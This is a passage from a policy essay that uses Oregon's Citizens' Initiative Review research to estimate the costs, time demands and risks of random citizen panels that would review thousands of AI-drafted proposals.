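The first panel showed that close reading can uncover a measure's less obvious effects. Measure 73, on the 2010 ballot, proposed a minimum sentence of 300 months for repeat offenders convicted of certain felony sex crimes, and at least 90 days in jail for some repeat drunk drivers. Between 67 and 73 percent of voters supported it in a September poll, but the panel opposed it by 21 to 3. Gastil reports that the hearings exposed possible consequences that even its supporters had not fully considered. For example, according to the panel's statement in the Citizens’ Initiative Review's *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021),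 the measure's definition of explicit material covered sexting. A voter who saw only the title, which mentioned sex crimes and drunk driving, would probably not have known this.

### Did the panels change votes?

Gastil and Knobloch (2021), in *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*, tested the statement on people who had not yet voted or opened the pamphlet, randomly showing them the panel's statement, the official summary, an introductory letter or nothing. Among the 431 who had decided how to vote, 40.5 percent of those who read the panel's statement supported Measure 73, compared with roughly two thirds in each of the other groups. People who had been undecided in August moved the most. Among them, 78 percent of those who read the statement opposed the measure, compared with 47 percent of the others.

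Measure 73 still passed with 56.9 percent of the vote. It would have failed if all voters had responded like the people in the experiment, but a majority never read the statement. The statement may have reduced support for the measure, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the rest of the campaign. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018), a peer-reviewed version of the research, supplements the experiment with a telephone survey that had partly mixed findings.

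In the last week of the campaign, more than half of those who had read a statement could not say which side the panel had taken. They were apparently responding to its arguments rather than treating it as a simple endorsement. That is closer to what Gastil hoped for when he proposed panels as a better guide than parties.

It is harder to say whether the changed votes were more often correct. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 reviews in five states, with 10,872 voters and 82 factual claims. People who hadn't read a panel's statement judged 44 percent of the claims correctly. The article reports about 60 percent for readers, but also a gain of about 10 percentage points, so the improvement was roughly 10 to 16 points, which is small by a standard measure of effect size. People who read only the panel's statement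 judged 50 percent of the claims correctly, compared with 44 percent for people who read only the official guide.

Only the review of Measure 73, which had such a large effect on votes, showed no gain in knowledge. Gastil and Knobloch's original evaluation had found that readers did learn more about that measure, so the result depends on the test. The statement may have persuaded people more than it informed them. A panel's page may also mislead readers. They did significantly worse on three of the 69 claims that the researchers could test with reasonable precision, though this could be chance given the number of tests.

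The gains were fairly even across the population. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) found no difference by education or interest in politics, which is encouraging because complicated propositions in Switzerland deter less educated voters most. Asian, Black and Hispanic readers gained slightly less than white readers. The share of confident, correct answers rose by about seven points among Hispanic readers and ten among white readers. One possible reason is that Oregon's panels of 20 to 24 people have room for only one or two members of any minority.

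Reaching voters remains the main difficulty. Awareness of the review rose from 43 percent in 2010 to 54 percent in 2014, according to survey results published by OIDP, a network for participatory democracy. In 2012, 53 percent of voters read one panel's statement and 44 percent read the other's. Few voters would read 3,000 such pages a year, so panels covering every AI-drafted proposal would probably have to make the decisions themselves instead of only advising voters.

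### A panel for every proposal

Suppose officials draw 200 citizens for each of the 3,000 proposals and each member spends four hours on it. The panels would need

3,000 × 200 = 600,000 places a year

600,000 × 4 = 2.4 million hours a year

In a country of ten million adults, each adult would serve about once every 17 years. The work would average about 14 minutes per adult per year, or 1 percent of the country's attention budget of 240 million hours. An average US rule takes roughly half an hour to an hour to read once, which leaves about three hours for questions, arguments and discussion. A panel reviewing a 1,105-page rule would need much more time.

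These panels would spend 800 person-hours on each proposal. An Oregon panel of 24 people working five eight-hour days spends 960, so the total is similar, but each member of the larger panel works a tenth as long. The Oregon results come from the longer format and may not carry over to a single afternoon. Using Oregon's format for every proposal would take 72,000 places and 2.9 million person-hours a year, and each adult would serve about once in 139 years.

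A larger panel is a more reliable sample. Willamette Week's *Independent Citizen Panel Endorses Proposed $3 Billion Tax Increase* (2016) reported that an Oregon panel of 20 endorsed the tax by 11 votes to 9, so one different member could have produced a tie. If 55 percent of informed citizens would reject a proposal, a random panel of 21 would still approve it about 32 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for a panel of 201. The larger panel would also include about ten members of a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, while an Oregon panel would have one.

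Even a panel of 200 people may not include anyone with the right experience. If one adult in 500 fishes for a living, two out of three such panels would have no fisher. Panels would therefore still need witnesses from the groups a proposal affects.

Panels avoid several of the problems with mass votes. Only members vote, so people who haven't read the proposal can't outvote those who have. Each member answers one question, so she doesn't get choice fatigue, and she serves too rarely to get voter fatigue. She also has more reason to study the proposal, because her vote is more likely to be decisive. On a 201-member panel, that chance is about one in 18 if each of the other members is equally likely to vote either way. For the bad proposal that would cost each resident of the imaginary town $200, her expected gain from voting correctly would be about $11 instead of 20 cents.

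However, she would know that most proposals are good and might approve hers too readily, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. But the testers were working alone, and nobody argued for refusing.

### Paying the members

Eleven dollars is still low pay for four hours. Oregon bases panel members' pay on the state's average weekly wage, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*. At an assumed $30 an hour, 2.4 million hours would cost $72 million a year, or $24,000 per proposal and $7.20 per adult. Staff, witnesses and travel would add more, perhaps a great deal.

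Unless panel members are paid, people who can't afford to miss work will decline, and the panel will no longer resemble the public. Quotas for age or party only partly correct this, since the people who accept may differ from those who refuse in ways that organisers don't measure. Compulsory service, as on juries, would reduce the problem but make the scheme less popular.

Oregon also shows how easily a government can let reviews lapse. A 2013 document from the Oregon Legislature describes a commission that had no permanent staff and relied on gifts and grants. Under state law, if the commission finds four months before an election that it has too little money, it can't hold reviews for that election. A citizen veto with the same rule would lapse whenever a government chose not to fund it. Legislators could prevent this by requiring a panel to review every proposal before it takes effect,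 so that a lack of money would hold up the proposal and leave the veto in place.

### What AI could do for a panel

Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) reports that Clay Shentrup, an Oregon software engineer with no money for a real citizen jury, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to simulate juries on three ballot measures in 2026. He put the results in a county voters' pamphlet and presented the exercise as a demonstration. One simulated jury split 12 to 11 on a question about increases in gas taxes and other fees, although polls suggested that voters would overwhelmingly reject the increases. Real people might also have become more divided after studying the question, or the simulation might have been wrong, and only a real panel could settle which.

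Twenty-three simulated jurors also amount to one model's judgement, which would be little check on a proposal that the same model had drafted.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI should support people's discussions and leave the judgement to them. It could summarise thousands of contributions, group similar opinions, translate and keep discussions civil, at little extra cost per added participant. They warn that AI summaries may leave out minority views. The paper argues for this approach but does not test it. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, judged that language models' potential in this field was still largely unrealised.

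AI could take over part of the moderation, and the savings could be large. Oregon uses two moderators for up to 24 people. At one moderator for every twelve members, the 3,000 panels would need about 200,000 hours of moderation a year, the work of about 120 full-time staff.

Oregon's panels hear two people on each side, but most AI-drafted proposals would have no organised opposition. Officials could have a different AI model prepare the case against each proposal and answer members' questions. Without that opposing case, all 200 members might depend on the drafter's own summary.

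### Citizens who are not drawn

The main objection to panels that decide is that most citizens would hold no veto in a given year. With 600,000 places, 94 percent of adults would not serve, and those who did would each judge one proposal out of 3,000. A resident who cares strongly about the bus route could do nothing about it if the lottery assigned her a tuna quota. Ársælsson and Gastil mention the philosopher Cristina Lafont among critics who worry about giving such panels authority, and reply that Oregon's review takes no authority from the electorate. That reply doesn't apply to a panel that can stop a policy by itself.

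An equal chance of serving is a kind of political equality, and juries already make more serious decisions about individuals. But voters may not accept the comparison with juries. The Living Library's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* summarises research in which people were on average unsure about panels or inclined to distrust them, even though the panels' statements informed and swayed them.

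A better reply is that a panel could refer a proposal to a general vote instead of vetoing it. This would work like the Swiss referendum, except that the vote would be called by a random group who had studied the proposal rather than by an organisation able to collect signatures. If panels referred 27 of the 30 bad proposals and 1 percent of the good ones, the country would hold about 57 votes a year, or 14 on each quarterly ballot. If they referred 5 percent of the good ones, there would be about 175 votes, or 44 per ballot, nearly as many as Californians faced in 1914. Referral would therefore need a fairly strict rule, such as a clear majority of the panel.

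Referral to a general vote returns the decision to people who know less than the panel. Most of the voters who passed Measure 73 did not read the available findings of a panel that had opposed it by seven to one. One compromise would be to make overwhelming rejections final and refer only close ones. Citizens outside the panel could also keep the right to petition for a general vote on a proposal that the panel had approved.

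The table applies each design to 3,000 proposals in a country of ten million adults. The hours for general votes are based on everyone studying every question for half an hour, which is far more than most people would do.

| Design | Proposals that citizens review | Hours a year | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of ten questions, four ballots a year | 40 | 200 million | Whoever fills the places or bundles proposals |
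| Signature threshold, with 6% challenged | 180 | 900 million | Organised groups and anyone who can buy signatures |
| Sorting, with 5% classed as important | 150 | 750 million | The sorter, especially if it is also the drafter |
| Panels that decide | 3,000 | 2.4 million | Whoever selects or briefs the members |
| Panels that refer 57 proposals to a general vote | 3,000, of which 57 by everyone | 287 million | Whoever selects or briefs the members, and campaigners in the general votes |

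Only the panels cover every proposal, and they need far fewer hours because a sample of citizens does the reading. Their small size also makes them easier to corrupt, since a briefing has to mislead 101 people instead of millions. Drawing members shortly before they meet would leave little time to bribe or lobby them, but it would not protect them from a biased briefing.

Whether panels are workable also depends on the ratio of people to proposals. If the drafter wrote 30,000 proposals a year, each adult in the country would serve about every 20 months, and members' pay would rise to $720 million. In a town of 10,000 adults, 3,000 proposals a year would require each resident to serve 60 times, for a total of 240 hours. If each resident gave 24 hours a year, the town could review 300 proposals, and its drafter could write no more than that.
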